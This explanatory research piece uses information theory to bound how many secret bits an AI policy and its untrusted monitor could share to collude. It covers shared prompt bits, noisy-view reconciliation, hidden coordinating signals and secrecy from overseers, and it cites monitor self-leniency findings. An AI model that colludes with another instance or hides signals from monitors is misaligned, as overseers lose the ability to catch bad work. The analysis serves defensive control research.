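# Information-theoretic limits on collusion between an AI policy and its untrusted monitor

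## What would a policy and its monitor need to share in order to collude?

Developers of AI systems often use one language model, the monitor, to check the work of another, the policy. The policy does the task, such as writing software or reading emails and running commands on a computer. The monitor reads the policy's output and either passes or flags it. The overseer, made up of people and trusted software, runs both models and decides what happens to flagged work. This arrangement saves a great deal of human attention, but it depends on the monitor reporting what it finds. The two models are colluding if the monitor passes bad work because the policy has put in a feature, called a coordinating signal, that the monitor treats as a reason to pass it.

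The question of how much signal a policy and its monitor could share resembles a problem that information theory has studied for decades. Two parties hold separate but correlated observations and try to turn them into common randomness, meaning random bits on which they agree with high probability, while a third party listens. *Communication for Generating Correlation* (Sudan, Tyagi and Watanabe, 2019) surveys this work. The theorems limit how many such bits the parties can get, however capable the parties are, which makes them attractive for reasoning about AI models whose abilities are uncertain. Whether the theorems apply to AI models at all depends on what the policy, the monitor and the overseer can each observe.

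### Policies and monitors in use

Ordinary products already use such pairs. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes one in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The main agent works inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer. To act outside it, the agent needs approval from a separate Codex agent running GPT-5.4 Thinking. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied 7. Trębacz and colleagues warn against relying on the system to stop a model that strategically hides its intent, since such a model could file a request that looks harmless.

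Anthropic's February 2026 sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a similar reviewer for proposed changes to Anthropic's own code. That monitor ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the predecessor of the model under assessment, and human reviewers also read the code. The monitor may therefore be a close relative of the policy. It may also be the same model, since coding agents commonly write code and then review their own proposals, as *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) notes. The paper also notes that safety researchers consider the case in which the monitor is misaligned and might decline to report another copy of itself. A monitor that might be misaligned is called "untrusted".

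Even when the policy and monitor are the same model, they can run as separate instances, meaning separate runs that each have their own context (the text the model has to work from) and no memory of other runs. This separation matters even without collusion. Khullar and colleagues had ten models rate actions for risk or correctness, and the models were more lenient when an action appeared as their own earlier turn in the conversation than when it appeared as material from the user in a fresh context. In one setting, this made them five times more likely to approve a code patch that had followed malicious instructions planted in the files. Ratings from a fresh context separated working patches from broken ones with a score of 0.99, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score fell to 0.89 when a model rated its patch in the same turn in which it wrote it.

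Khullar and colleagues think this bias is unlikely to have the same roots as collusion. But because of it, a monitor's leniency toward a copy of itself is not by itself evidence of a signal between them. From here on, the policy and monitor are separate instances, each with a fresh context, so any information passing between them must go through something the overseer could in principle identify.

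### Agreement, secrecy and a channel

To collude, a policy and its monitor need a shared signaling convention, secrecy about that convention, and enough freedom in their behavior to send the signal. Bridge partners who want to cheat need the same things. They might agree that a pause before bidding means a strong hand, but this works only if the other players don't know the convention and the game leaves players free to pause.

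To collude, a policy and its monitor need agreement, secrecy and a channel. Agreement means that they share a convention, so the monitor responds to the same feature that the policy puts in its output. Secrecy means that the overseer does not know the convention. The channel is the room in the output for the signal, which depends on how many free choices the policy has when writing it. A thousand-line program leaves many such choices, while a bare "yes" or "no" leaves almost none.

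To collude, a policy and its monitor need a shared convention for what a signal means, or the policy's marks on its work will have no effect. They also need a channel through which the policy can send the signal. Keeping the convention secret from the overseer helps but isn't strictly necessary, because a known convention can still succeed if nobody checks for it. However, an overseer who knows the convention can search for the signal, erase it, or plant it in bad work to see whether the monitor lets the work through.

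Each resource could come from several places.

| Source | Agreement | Secrecy | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers that training produces) | Identical in two copies, along with any habits they encode | The overseer has the file but cannot easily read conventions out of it | None |
| Training data | The same for copies, and partly the same for models from different developers | Weak where the text is public | None |
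| Prompts | Only the parts that go to both instances | None if the overseer wrote or logged them | None |
| Shared files | Anything that both instances can read | Depends on whether the overseer reads them too | Yes, if the policy can write to them |
| Sampling randomness (the random draws by which a model picks each next word) | None, unless both instances use the same random seed | Strong, unless the overseer records the draws | Gives the policy several acceptable outputs to choose from |

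No single row gives the policy and monitor everything they need to collude. For example, private random draws are very hard for the overseer to guess, but they are just as hard for the monitor to guess. Two copies of a model have identical weights, but the overseer has those weights too because it stores the file.

Using a different model as the monitor weakens agreement, but by less than one might hope. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measures the similarity of two models by the overlap in their mistakes, adjusted for chance. Models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, and mistakes grew more alike as models became more capable. Similar mistakes are much weaker than a convention about which work to pass, but they make it hard to argue that two models have nothing in common just because different companies trained them.

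### The three views

Let X be everything the policy can observe, Y everything the monitor can observe, and Z everything the overseer can observe. It is simplest to define these three views as they stand just before the policy writes anything, so that its output counts as a separate message, which both the monitor and the overseer may read.

The theory treats X, Y and Z as random variables, quantities that take different values with certain probabilities. This suits prompts, files and random draws, which change from run to run. It suits weights less well, because they are the same in every run and so contribute no randomness. Two copies of a model might still settle on the same conspicuous choice, called a focal point, without sharing any random bits, and the measures below do not capture that kind of agreement.

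### Measuring what the views have in common

The basic measure is entropy, written H(X), which is the average uncertainty about X in bits. It is the sum of p(x) log₂(1/p(x)) over every possible value x, where p(x) is the probability of x. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The Codex reviewer's verdict, with 7 denials in 720 requests, has an entropy of only about 0.08 bits, because always guessing approval would be right about 99% of the time.

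Entropy is an average, so it can overstate how hard a convention is to guess. Min-entropy depends only on the most likely value and equals log₂(1/p), where p is that value's probability. If a convention is the obvious one half the time and otherwise one of 1,024 equally likely alternatives, its entropy is 6 bits. Its min-entropy is only 1 bit, because an overseer who guesses the obvious convention is right half the time. Sudan and colleagues treat min-entropy, computed given what the eavesdropper has seen, as the more relevant measure when the parties have limited data.

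Mutual information measures how much two views have to do with each other:

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair taken together. Suppose that the policy and the monitor each see 8 random bits, of which 3 come from a file that both can read and the other 5 are private. Together they see 13 different bits, so I(X;Y) = 8 + 8 − 13 = 3 bits. Mutual information is zero exactly when the two views are independent.

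Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z), accounts for what the overseer knows, Z. It is the mutual information between X and Y that remains, on average, once Z is known. If the overseer also reads the common file, the 3 bits drop to 0.

Knowing more does not always help the overseer in this way. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures*, a set of lecture notes from 2016, gives a counterexample in which X and Z are independent fair bits, and Y is 0 when they match and 1 when they differ. Y alone gives no information about X, so I(X;Y) = 0, but anyone who has both Y and Z can work out X, so I(X;Y|Z) = 1 bit. If the policy holds X and the monitor holds Y, then an overseer who lets the monitor read Z enables it to recover X, while the overseer, who has Z but not Y, still knows nothing about X. Publishing a harmless-looking random value can therefore create common information between the policy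 and the monitor.

The last tool is the data processing inequality. If Y depends on X, and W depends on X only through Y, then I(X;W) ≤ I(X;Y), so processing Y cannot add information about X. If a fair bit passes through a step that flips it with probability 0.1, the result has 0.53 bits of information about the original. After a second such step, 0.32 bits remain. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes give a sharper version for this kind of noise. A step that flips a bit with probability δ lets through at most a fraction (1 − 2δ)² of the information that reaches it, which is 64% when δ is 0.1.

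Arguments about defences often rely on this inequality. If trusted software rewords the policy's output before the monitor reads it, the monitor can learn no more about the policy's message than the reworded text preserves, however capable it is. This limit holds only if the monitor has no other source of information about the message. A file that both instances can read opens a second route, and the inequality then has to account for that file too.

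### The noisy pair

One small example, the noisy pair, illustrates most of the theory. The policy and the monitor each see one random bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the two bits differ with probability ε. Information theorists call this a doubly symmetric binary source, and *Rényi Common Information for Doubly Symmetric Binary Sources* (2024) gives its probabilities as (1 − ε)/2 for each of the two matching combinations and ε/2 for each of the two mismatches. It crudely models two instances that look at nearly the same material, with ε representing everything that makes their views differ, such as a different prompt or a file that one of them sees in an altered form.

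Its mutual information takes three steps. Each bit alone is fair, so H(X) = H(Y) = 1. The pair together has the uncertainty of one fair bit plus the uncertainty about whether the other bit differs from it. That second part is the binary entropy h(ε) = ε log₂(1/ε) + (1 − ε) log₂(1/(1 − ε)), so H(X,Y) = 1 + h(ε). Subtracting gives

I(X;Y) = 1 + 1 − (1 + h(ε)) = 1 − h(ε)

| ε | How often the bits match | h(ε) | Mutual information per pair (bits) |
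|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 0.97 | 0.03 |

Information falls off much faster than matching does. Two views that coincide in nine places out of ten sound almost identical, and yet nearly half of the information has gone, because neither party can tell *which* tenth is wrong. At ε = 0.4 the bits still match more often than not, but a thousand pairs hold only about 29 bits of mutual information between them. (At ε = 0.5 the bits are independent and nothing is left.)

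These figures measure dependence, which is weaker than agreement. With a mutual information of 0.53 bits per pair, the policy and the monitor may still be unable to each write down the same 530 bits after a thousand pairs. A separate quantity, the secret key capacity, measures how much of the common information the overseer lacks.

### What the model assumes

The noisy pair, and most of the theory around it, rests on assumptions that real models meet only roughly.

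The theory assumes that both parties know the joint distribution of X and Y and have agreed in advance on the best procedure for exploiting it. In practice, nobody can write down the joint distribution of a coding agent's context and its reviewer's. Two instances with no memory of each other also cannot meet beforehand to choose a procedure, so any procedure they have must come from training or from something they both read. These differences mostly favour the overseer, because any limit on what perfectly prepared parties can do also applies to badly prepared ones.

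The standard results also concern long runs of independent symbols, each with the same probabilities, whereas each word in a text depends on the words before it. Dependence can change the result drastically. Suppose that two instances each read a file of 1,000 random bits, and that nine times in ten the files are identical and otherwise they are unrelated. Each position then differs with probability 0.05, just as in a noisy pair with ε = 0.05. If the errors were independent, the chance that all 1,000 bits match would be about 5 in 10²³, but here it is 90%. An overseer who measured only the average error rate would badly underestimate what the two instances have in common.

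*One-Shot Variable-Length Secret Key Agreement Approaching Mutual Information* (2018) does not assume independence. It considers a single draw of X and Y from any distribution, where the parties may also exchange messages in the open. They can agree on a secret key whose length is within a constant and a logarithmic term of the mutual information. The bound guarantees a key of roughly 80 bits when the mutual information is 100 bits, but guarantees nothing when it is 10 bits. Mutual information therefore remains a reasonable guide to key length for large, irregular views, provided it is computed for the whole view and not symbol by symbol.

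The assumption of unlimited computation should worry an overseer most, because it applies to everyone. It makes the limits safer by overestimating what the policy and the monitor can do, but it also overestimates what the overseer can do. An overseer with unlimited computation and access to the weights could work out everything that two copies would do with a given input, so nothing that follows from the weights and the logged prompts alone would be secret. Real overseers have the same weights but cannot do this. A convention encoded in the weights adds nothing to I(X;Y|Z), since Z includes the weights, even if no human has ever noticed it.

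## How many random bits can two instances agree on?

If the policy sends the monitor nothing, each instance must apply a rule to its own view to produce a string of bits. The two strings should match, and they must also be random, because two parties who always write 0 agree every time but share no random bits. The mutual information between the two views is an upper limit on how many random bits they can agree on, but the actual number is usually far lower, and over long runs it is often zero. A short message from the policy raises the number a great deal, and in practice there is always a message, because the monitor reads the policy's output.

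### The part that both views contain exactly

In 1973 the information theorists Gács and Körner worked out the long-run rate of agreement without a message. Two parties see n independent draws of the pair (X, Y). Each applies a function to its own n symbols, and the outputs must match with a probability that approaches 1 as n grows. Yu and Tan (2022), in *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions*, give the largest possible rate, in bits per draw, as

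C = max H(f(X)), over all functions f and g for which f(X) = g(Y) with certainty.

The two parties can use only features that each can compute from its own view with no risk of a mismatch. The rate at which these features yield shared random bits is the Gács–Körner common information.

We can find the best f from a graph with one dot for each possible value of X, one for each possible value of Y, and a line between an X value and a Y value if they can occur together. The graph may fall into separate pieces. The two parties' values always lie in the same piece, and each party can tell from its own value which piece that is, so both can write down its label. They cannot do better, because f cannot vary within a piece. If x and x′ can both occur with the same y, then f(x) and f(x′) must both equal g(y), and repeating this argument along the lines covers the whole piece. The common information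 is therefore the entropy of the label, which is zero if the graph is connected.

In the earlier example, where two 8-bit views share 3 bits from a common file, there are eight pieces, one for each value of those 3 bits. The common information is therefore 3 bits, which equals the mutual information. *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem* (Csirmaz, 2023) proves that the two are equal only when X and Y are independent within every piece, so that the piece's label accounts for all the dependence between them.

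Mutual information can be large even when common information is zero. Suppose that two people read separate clocks at the same random second of the day, and that the second clock is equally likely to match the first or be one second ahead. The mutual information is about 15.4 bits out of a possible 16.4. But a reading of 10:00:01 on the second clock is compatible with both 10:00:00 and 10:00:01 on the first. The same is true of every other second, so a chain of compatible readings connects the whole graph, and the common information is zero.

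But if both people round down to the minute, they get the same minute, out of 1,440, about 99.2% of the time, which gives them more than 10 bits. The theorem allows this because it concerns long runs. Over 100 independent readings, the rounded times all match only 43% of the time. Rounding to the hour makes mismatches rarer, but over enough readings the two times will fall on opposite sides of an hour boundary.

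The noisy pair behaves the same way. All four combinations of bits can occur whenever ε is strictly between 0 and 1, so the common information is zero whether ε is 0.1 or one in a billion. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) notes that two views can be "highly correlated and yet have nothing explicitly in common".

Tolerating a few mismatches does not raise the rate. Yu and Tan's proof uses a lemma that if two outputs nearly always match, the piece labels alone nearly determine them, with an error that does not depend on n. In Gács and Körner's original version, where the outputs must also be close to uniform, the limit on the rate stays the same even if the parties accept failure half the time.

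The theorem's usefulness to an overseer depends on what counts as one draw. In the earlier example, two 1,000-bit files are identical nine times in ten and otherwise unrelated. Their common information is zero because any two files can occur together. But a single draw usually gives the instances 1,000 matching bits, and a policy may only need to collude once. Zero common information rules out agreement that keeps growing as draws accumulate, but it does not limit how many bits the instances can agree on from the first few draws.

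### One fair bit

Bounds for short strings need a different measure. The maximal correlation of X and Y is

ρ = max corr(f(X), g(Y)),

where the maximum runs over all real-valued, non-constant functions f and g. It is 0 only when X and Y are independent. When the views have finitely many possible values, Yu and Tan show that ρ reaches 1 exactly when the Gács–Körner common information is positive. For the noisy pair ρ is just the ordinary correlation of the two bits, 1 − 2ε, which is 0.8 at ε = 0.1.

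Maximal correlation, ρ, is useful because it does not grow with repetition. For independent draws, it equals the largest value that any single draw has, a property that Sudan and colleagues call tensorization. A thousand noisy pairs at ε = 0.1 contain a thousand times as much mutual information as one pair, but their maximal correlation is still 0.8, as it would be for any number of pairs.

In 1975 Witsenhausen used this to limit agreement on a single bit. Write each party's output as +1 or −1, and require both outputs to be fair. Their correlation is then the probability that they agree minus the probability that they disagree, or 2P(agree) − 1. No functions of the two views can have a correlation above ρ, so

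P(agree) ≤ (1 + ρ)/2.

For the noisy pair, the right-hand side is 1 − ε. The parties reach this value if each outputs its bit from the first pair and ignores the rest. At ε = 0.1, they can therefore agree on a fair bit 90% of the time, and no amount of additional data can raise that rate.

Witsenhausen showed that the parties cannot drive the probability of disagreeing on a single bit to zero. Sudan and colleagues' survey misstates this result as showing that they cannot agree on a single bit with "non-vanishing" probability, but even two independent coins match half the time. An overseer who relied on the survey's version would conclude that a little noise prevents all coordination without a message, when it leaves one-bit coordination almost intact.

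If each party takes the majority value of a very long run of its bits, the two majorities match only about 79.5% of the time at ε = 0.1, by Yu and Tan's central limit calculation. This is worse than copying one bit. Averaging helps when a scientist repeats a noisy measurement of one fixed quantity, because the errors cancel, but here each noisy pair concerns a fresh random bit. The margin is often narrow, and then a few mismatched bits can give the two parties opposite majorities.

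For other distributions, however, copying a single symbol is not always the best strategy. *Decidability of Non-Interactive Simulation of Joint Distributions* (Ghazi, Kamath and Sudan, 2016) discusses a source in which the pair (X, Y) is equally likely to be (0,0), (0,1) or (1,0). Its maximal correlation is 0.5, so Witsenhausen's bound limits agreement on a fair bit to 75%. The parties can reach 62.5% with one draw and some private randomness, and at least 66.7% with many draws. At the time, nobody had determined where between 66.7% and 75% the maximum lies. The paper proves that an algorithm can answer such questions to any desired accuracy, but the upper bound on its running time is doubly exponential, and Ghazi and colleagues did not run it on this example.

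They also give a case that is more relevant to measurement. Suppose most draws are only weakly correlated, but with a small probability α a draw is of a special kind that both parties recognise and on which they match perfectly. A handful of draws will probably include no special ones, so the parties will look almost independent. Once the number of draws is well above 1/α, at least one is probably special, and the parties can take their bit from it with hardly any risk of disagreeing. At α = 0.001, 100 draws include a special one only about 10% of the time, while 3,000 draws do so 95% of the time. An overseer who estimated the correlation between two contexts from a few short excerpts could easily miss a rare passage that both contain word for word.

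### Longer strings

Bogdanov and Mossel (2010), in *On extracting common random bits from correlated sources*, took the noisy pair and asked about k bits at once. Their motivation was hardware. Tiny manufacturing differences between circuits can serve as a serial number, but two readings of the same circuit differ slightly, and the engineer would like both readings to give the same number. Bogdanov and Mossel proved that if each party's output is uniform on k bits, then

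P(all k bits agree) ≤ 2^(−kε/(1 − ε)),

however many noisy pairs the parties have and whatever functions they use.

The proof rests on hypercontractivity, a precise form of the idea that noise smooths things out. Write ‖f‖ₚ for the p-norm of f, which is the p-th root of the average of |f|^p. A larger p gives more weight to rare, extreme values. Now take a function f of X and replace it by its average given Y, which is the best guess at f(X) for somebody who only sees Y. This averaging flattens the peaks of f. The pair is (p, q)-hypercontractive if, for every f,

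‖E[f(X) | Y]‖ₚ ≤ ‖f(X)‖_q

with q smaller than p. For the noisy pair, a classic theorem by Bonami establishes that this holds exactly when (q − 1)/(p − 1) ≥ ρ². More noise means a smaller ρ, and hence a stronger inequality.

The argument then takes four steps.

1. Split the event "the strings agree" into 2^k separate events, one for each string z. In each of them the policy's view falls in the set of inputs that lead it to write z, and the monitor's view falls in its own such set. Since the outputs are uniform, every one of these sets has probability 2^(−k).
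2. Use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to reduce the problem to the case where the two parties use the same set A for z.
3. Apply hypercontractivity to the function that is 1 on A and 0 elsewhere. This gives P(both views fall in A) ≤ P(A)^(1/(1 − ε)).
4. Add up the 2^k terms. Each is at most 2^(−k/(1 − ε)), so the total is at most 2^(k − k/(1 − ε)), which equals 2^(−kε/(1 − ε)).

Nearly all of the argument's substance is in step 3. Suppose that A has probability 1/1,024, as for a 10-bit string. When X falls in A, Y would always fall in A too if the views were identical, but would do so only once in 1,024 times if they were independent. At ε = 0.1, Y falls in A at most 46% of the time when X does. This is because a small set has so much boundary relative to its size that random flips carry many of its points outside, whatever its shape.

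The obvious strategy is for each party to copy its first k bits, which succeeds with probability (1 − ε)^k. The table compares this with the upper limit.

| Noise ε | Method | 10 bits | 100 bits | 1,000 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Copying | 0.990 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.001 | Upper limit | 0.993 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | Copying | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.01 | Upper limit | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.0009 |
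| 0.1 | Copying | 0.35 | 0.00003 | about 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 0.1 | Upper limit | 0.46 | 0.0005 | about 10⁻³³ |

The bound also limits how many bits the parties can agree on at a given success rate. At ε = 0.01, copying gives them about 69 bits with probability one half, and no method can give them more than 99 at that rate. For any fixed success rate, the theorem allows at most 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, times as many bits as copying does. An overseer who wants a quick estimate can therefore calculate how often two copied strings would match and allow a moderate margin above that.

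Copying is not quite optimal. Bogdanov and Mossel show that when k is at least 10 + 2(1 − ε)/ε, a method using a codebook chosen in advance comes within a factor of roughly √(kε) of the upper limit, up to a constant. But the constant is so small that at ε = 0.1 their guarantee overtakes copying only at around 260 bits, where either method works about once in a trillion attempts. At success rates useful to a colluding policy, other methods can improve on copying only modestly.

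Two noisy strings can still be very similar. If the parties care only about the expected number of matching bits, copying is exactly optimal, and at ε = 0.01 it gives them 99 matching bits out of 100 on average. But they don't know which bits differ. This matters when one wrong bit makes the whole string useless, as with a password or an index into a list, but much less when the monitor can accept an approximate match.

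The theorem also covers outputs that are not uniform. Bogdanov and Mossel replace k with the output's min-entropy t, which gives a bound of 2^(−tε/(1 − ε)). The more predictable the output, the weaker this limit on agreement. For example, if each party picks the obvious convention half the time, the min-entropy is only 1 bit, and at ε = 0.1 the theorem limits agreement only to about 93%.

### What a message adds

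Suppose the policy can now send bits to the monitor. If their views were independent, each bit sent would give them one shared random bit, since the policy could generate a random bit and send it. When their views are correlated, they can agree on more random bits than the policy sends. Ahlswede and Csiszár studied how many more, and Sudan and colleagues describe their result and later extensions.

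The parties see n draws of (X, Y) and may exchange nR bits without error. They want to agree on as many nearly uniform bits as possible, with failure probability tending to zero. The common randomness capacity C(R) is the maximum number of agreed bits per draw. It equals the Gács–Körner common information at R = 0 and rises concavely with R.

The easiest point on the curve to understand is the one where the monitor recovers all of X. The monitor already knows a good deal about X from Y, so the policy only needs to send H(X|Y) bits per draw, the uncertainty about X that remains when Y is known. At ε = 0.1, that is h(0.1) = 0.47 bits. Both parties then have all of X, which is 1 bit per draw. They therefore agree on 0.53 more bits per draw than the policy sends, which equals the mutual information between X and Y.

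From there on the policy can only add fresh random bits at the price of one bit sent for each bit agreed, so

C(R) = I(X;Y) + R for every R from that point upwards.

Mutual information is therefore the largest surplus the parties can obtain, but they need a message to obtain it.

With a shorter message, the policy can settle for a coarser description of X. Call the description U, and suppose that it depends on Y only through X. Picking out one description takes I(U;X) bits per draw. The monitor can already narrow the possibilities down by I(U;Y) bits, so the message has to supply only the difference. For a single message at low rates this gives

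C(R) = max I(U;X), over all U for which I(U;X) − I(U;Y) ≤ R.

The initial slope of this one-message curve is the number of agreed bits per bit sent when the message is very short. It equals 1/(1 − s\*), where s\* also comes from hypercontractivity. If q is the smallest value that works for a given p, s\* is the limit of q/p as p goes to infinity. For the noisy pair, q = 1 + ρ²(p − 1), so s\* = ρ². At ε = 0.1, s\* is 0.64 and the slope is 1/0.36, or about 2.8.

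| What the parties agree on (ε = 0.1) | Bits sent per draw | Bits agreed per draw | Agreed per bit sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A very coarse description of X | Close to 0 | Close to 0 | 2.8 |
| X with each bit flipped with probability 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 2.5 |
| X itself | 0.47 | 1.00 | 2.1 |
| X and half a fresh random bit | 0.97 | 1.50 | 1.5 |

Each bit sent therefore yields the most agreed bits when the parties have a large amount of noisy material and extract only a little randomness from it. At ε = 0.01, the initial slope is about 25 agreed bits per bit sent, so a policy with plenty of closely matching context could in theory use a 4-bit message to agree on 100 bits with its monitor.

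These rates assume a failure probability that goes to zero. If the parties put up with frequent failure, they can get by with a shorter message, and Sudan and colleagues describe a result by Guruswami and Radhakrishnan that connects the two extremes. To agree on k bits with a probability of 2^(−θk), using one message and any number of noisy pairs, the parties need about

k × [(1 − ρ²)(1 − θ) − 2ρ√((1 − ρ²)θ)]

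bits of communication. Take k = 100 and ε = 0.1. Reliable agreement costs about 36 bits. With no message at all the formula gives back Bogdanov and Mossel's limit, a success rate of about 1 in 2,200. In between, a success rate of 1 in 32 requires about 13 bits. The proof of the lower limit assumes that the agreed string depends only on the sender's view, and Sudan and colleagues list the general case among the open problems.

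*Communication with Imperfectly Shared Randomness* (2014) proves that, unless the correlation is perfect, the communication must grow in proportion to the number of agreed bits, even if both parties may send messages. This is encouraging for the overseer, because two instances with noisy views can agree on a long string only if the output has room for a long message, perhaps a third of the string's length at ε = 0.1.

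### Rounds, samples and computation

In the simplest review, the policy sends one output and the monitor gives a verdict. Many real pipelines have a loop in which the monitor returns comments and the policy tries again. Do the extra messages help the two agree on random bits?

Extra rounds of communication do not help with noisy pairs, at least when the probability of agreement must approach 1. Bafna, Ghazi and colleagues (2018), in *Communication-Rounds Tradeoffs for Common Randomness and Secret Key Generation*, credit this result to Tyagi and say that Liu, Cuff and Verdú later extended it to every pair of binary sources. But the views of two language models are not binary sources, and Bafna and colleagues construct other distributions for which the number of rounds makes a very large difference.

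In this construction, each party holds n long strings. The strings are unrelated, except that both parties have the same string at one position, and neither knows which. To find it, they must follow a chain of lookup tables that alternates between them, with each table giving the place to look in the next. If they take turns, each message needs only about log₂ n bits, or about 20 bits for n = 1,000,000. With about half as many rounds, they must exchange nearly n bits in total, apart from logarithmic factors, to agree on more than a short string.

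Such a source is artificial, but it resembles an ordinary situation that can arise when two instances have large contexts that share one document, and references scattered across both contexts lead to it. An overseer who allows ten rounds of revision cannot assume that the limits for a single message still apply.

*Resource-Efficient Common Randomness and Secret-Key Schemes* (Ghazi and Jayram, 2017) gives a formula for the general case, based on two measures of what a conversation reveals. The external information cost is what an outsider who reads all the messages learns about the two inputs. The internal information cost is what the two parties learn about each other's inputs, and it is smaller because each party can already guess part of what the other sends. Over long runs, the best ratio of agreed bits to bits sent equals the best ratio of external to internal cost, so correlation helps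 the parties to the extent that their messages reveal more to an outsider than to the parties themselves.

Ghazi and Jayram's main contribution is to reduce the amount of data needed. Earlier methods that reached the best message length needed a number of noisy pairs exponential in k, which for 100 bits would be more than any context could hold. They also relied on codebooks that had been proved to exist but not explicitly constructed. Ghazi and Jayram describe explicit methods for which the number of pairs grows only polynomially with k. These methods still take an impractical amount of computation because they involve decoding an error-correcting code from a very large number of errors. Real models would therefore probably fall well short of the theoretical limits, though how far short is unclear. A model could happen to learn a crude method such as copying during training, and copying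 is already close to the best possible method without a message.

### Two instances of one model

Suppose trusted software labels each task with a random 128-bit identifier and puts it into both prompts. The policy and the monitor then share 128 random bits without exchanging a message and with no risk of error. More generally, when two prompts are identical, their Gács–Körner common information equals the full entropy of the prompt, so both instances have access to every random bit in it. Most prompts contain such bits by accident, in dates, file names and session numbers. If the software instead draws a separate identifier for each instance, the identifiers provide no shared bits.

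If both instances get the identifier, but each bit in the monitor's copy is flipped with a probability of 1%, the full 128 bits match 28% of the time. No method could produce 128 uniform bits that agree more than 41% of the time. At 10% noise, the full strings match about once in 700,000 attempts, and the upper limit for any method is about once in 19,000. The first ten bits still match 90% of the time at 1% noise and 35% of the time at 10% noise, compared with about 0.1% for two independent ten-bit strings.

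The policy could also use its output to correct the errors that noise introduces. Restoring all 128 bits takes a message of about 10 bits at 1% noise and about 60 bits at 10% noise. These figures use long-run rates, which somewhat underestimate the length needed for a string this short. A program or a long report has room for either message, but a one-word answer is too short even for the 10-bit message.

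The software also has to add noise to each instance's copy separately. If it garbles a document once and gives both instances the same copy, their views still match exactly and the common information is as large as before.

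## How much of what they share can stay secret from the overseer?

If a 128-bit identifier appears in both prompts, the policy and the monitor share 128 bits, but the overseer's software wrote the identifier and can look it up. Shared bits that the overseer lacks are more dangerous. If the policy uses k of them to mark bad work, an overseer who tries to guess the mark succeeds with probability 2^(−k), or about one in a million for 20 bits.

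Cryptographers call shared bits that an eavesdropper doesn't know a secret key. Maurer (1993), *Secret key agreement by public discussion from common information*, asked how long a key two parties can create if they start with correlated observations but no key, and an enemy with its own observations hears everything they say to each other. Ahlswede and Csiszár formulated the problem independently in the same year, according to TU Berlin's *Secret Key Generation from Common Randomness*. For a policy and its monitor, the answer depends mainly on how good the overseer's records are. If the overseer has an exact record of everything the policy sees, the two can't create a secret key.

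### Agreeing on a key in the open

In each of n independent draws of (X, Y, Z), the policy sees X, the monitor sees Y and the overseer sees Z. The policy and the monitor then exchange messages, which the overseer reads but does not alter, before each of the two writes down a string. The strings must match with probability close to 1 and look uniformly random to the overseer, even given its Z values and all the messages. The secret key capacity is the largest number of shared secret bits per draw that the policy and the monitor can reach as n grows.

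Two parties who hold correlated data can create a shared secret even while a third hears everything they say. *Secret key agreement from correlated data, with no prior information* (Zimand, 2019) gives a simple example. One party knows a line in the plane, and the other knows a point on that line. The first party announces the slope, and the second uses it with the point to work out where the line crosses the vertical axis. Both now know this intercept, but a listener who heard only the slope has learned nothing about it.

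If all the coordinates come from a number system with 256 elements, the line and the point each take 16 bits to describe and have 8 bits of mutual information. The announcement uses 8 bits, and the intercept is an 8-bit secret. Chains of points and lines connect every line to every other, so the Gács–Körner common information is zero and the announcement is necessary.

In the theory, the parties can negotiate in full view of the overseer. A colluding policy must also hide the negotiation in work that looks ordinary, so the limits below, if anything, overstate how much it and the monitor can keep secret.

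### Reconciling the two views

When noise makes the two views differ, one party first has to help the other correct its copy. The policy can do this by sending a fingerprint of X, a short string computed from X with a hash function. The monitor lists every string that X could plausibly be, given Y, and picks the one whose fingerprint matches.

If the policy and monitor share 1,000 noisy pairs with ε = 0.1, the monitor knows that X probably differs from Y in about 100 places, but not which ones. That leaves roughly 2^469 candidates, so the fingerprint needs about 469 bits, or H(X|Y) = 0.47 bits per pair. Every extra bit halves the chance that a wrong candidate matches the fingerprint by accident. This is called Slepian–Wolf coding, after the two information theorists who found the minimum message length in 1973. The policy doesn't need to know Y. Even if it could see exactly where the monitor's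 copy was wrong, it would still need about 469 bits to describe the errors.

### Removing what the overseer knows

Both parties now have X, but the overseer knows something about X from Z and the fingerprint. In the second stage, privacy amplification, the parties use another hash function to turn X into a shorter string that the overseer knows almost nothing about.

Parity shows why this works. Suppose the overseer can guess each bit of X with 80% accuracy. Its guess about whether ten of those bits contain an odd or even number of ones is right only 50.3% of the time, because a single wrong bit reverses the answer. A good hash function computes every bit of its output by mixing many input bits in a similar way.

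The leftover hash lemma makes the idea precise. Choose the function at random from a family in which any two different inputs have the same l-bit output with probability at most 2^(−l). Let H_min be the min-entropy of X given Z, and let m be the number of bits in the messages so far. Sudan and colleagues state a version of the lemma in which, leaving aside a term for improbable cases,

distance from a perfect key ≤ ½ × √(2^(l + m − H_min)).

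The distance is the largest advantage any test could have in distinguishing the real key from a random string independent of Z and the messages. If the key is 40 bits shorter than H_min − m, the distance is below one in two million. An m-bit message shortens the key by at most m bits, whatever the message contains. For a known distribution, some fixed function in the family does as well as a random choice, so the parties need not send the function if both already know it.

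Over long runs, H(X|Z) per draw can take the place of min-entropy. The parties start with H(X|Z) bits that the overseer lacks and give up H(X|Y) of them in the fingerprint, which leaves

H(X|Z) − H(X|Y) = I(X;Y) − I(X;Z).

### Bounds on the capacity

The monitor could equally well send the fingerprint, so that both parties end up with Y. The key rate is then I(X;Y) − I(Y;Z). The parties can choose the better direction, and this gives Maurer's lower bound. With an upper bound that Maurer also proved, the secret key capacity S satisfies

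I(X;Y) − min{I(X;Z), I(Y;Z)} ≤ S ≤ min{I(X;Y), I(X;Y|Z)}.

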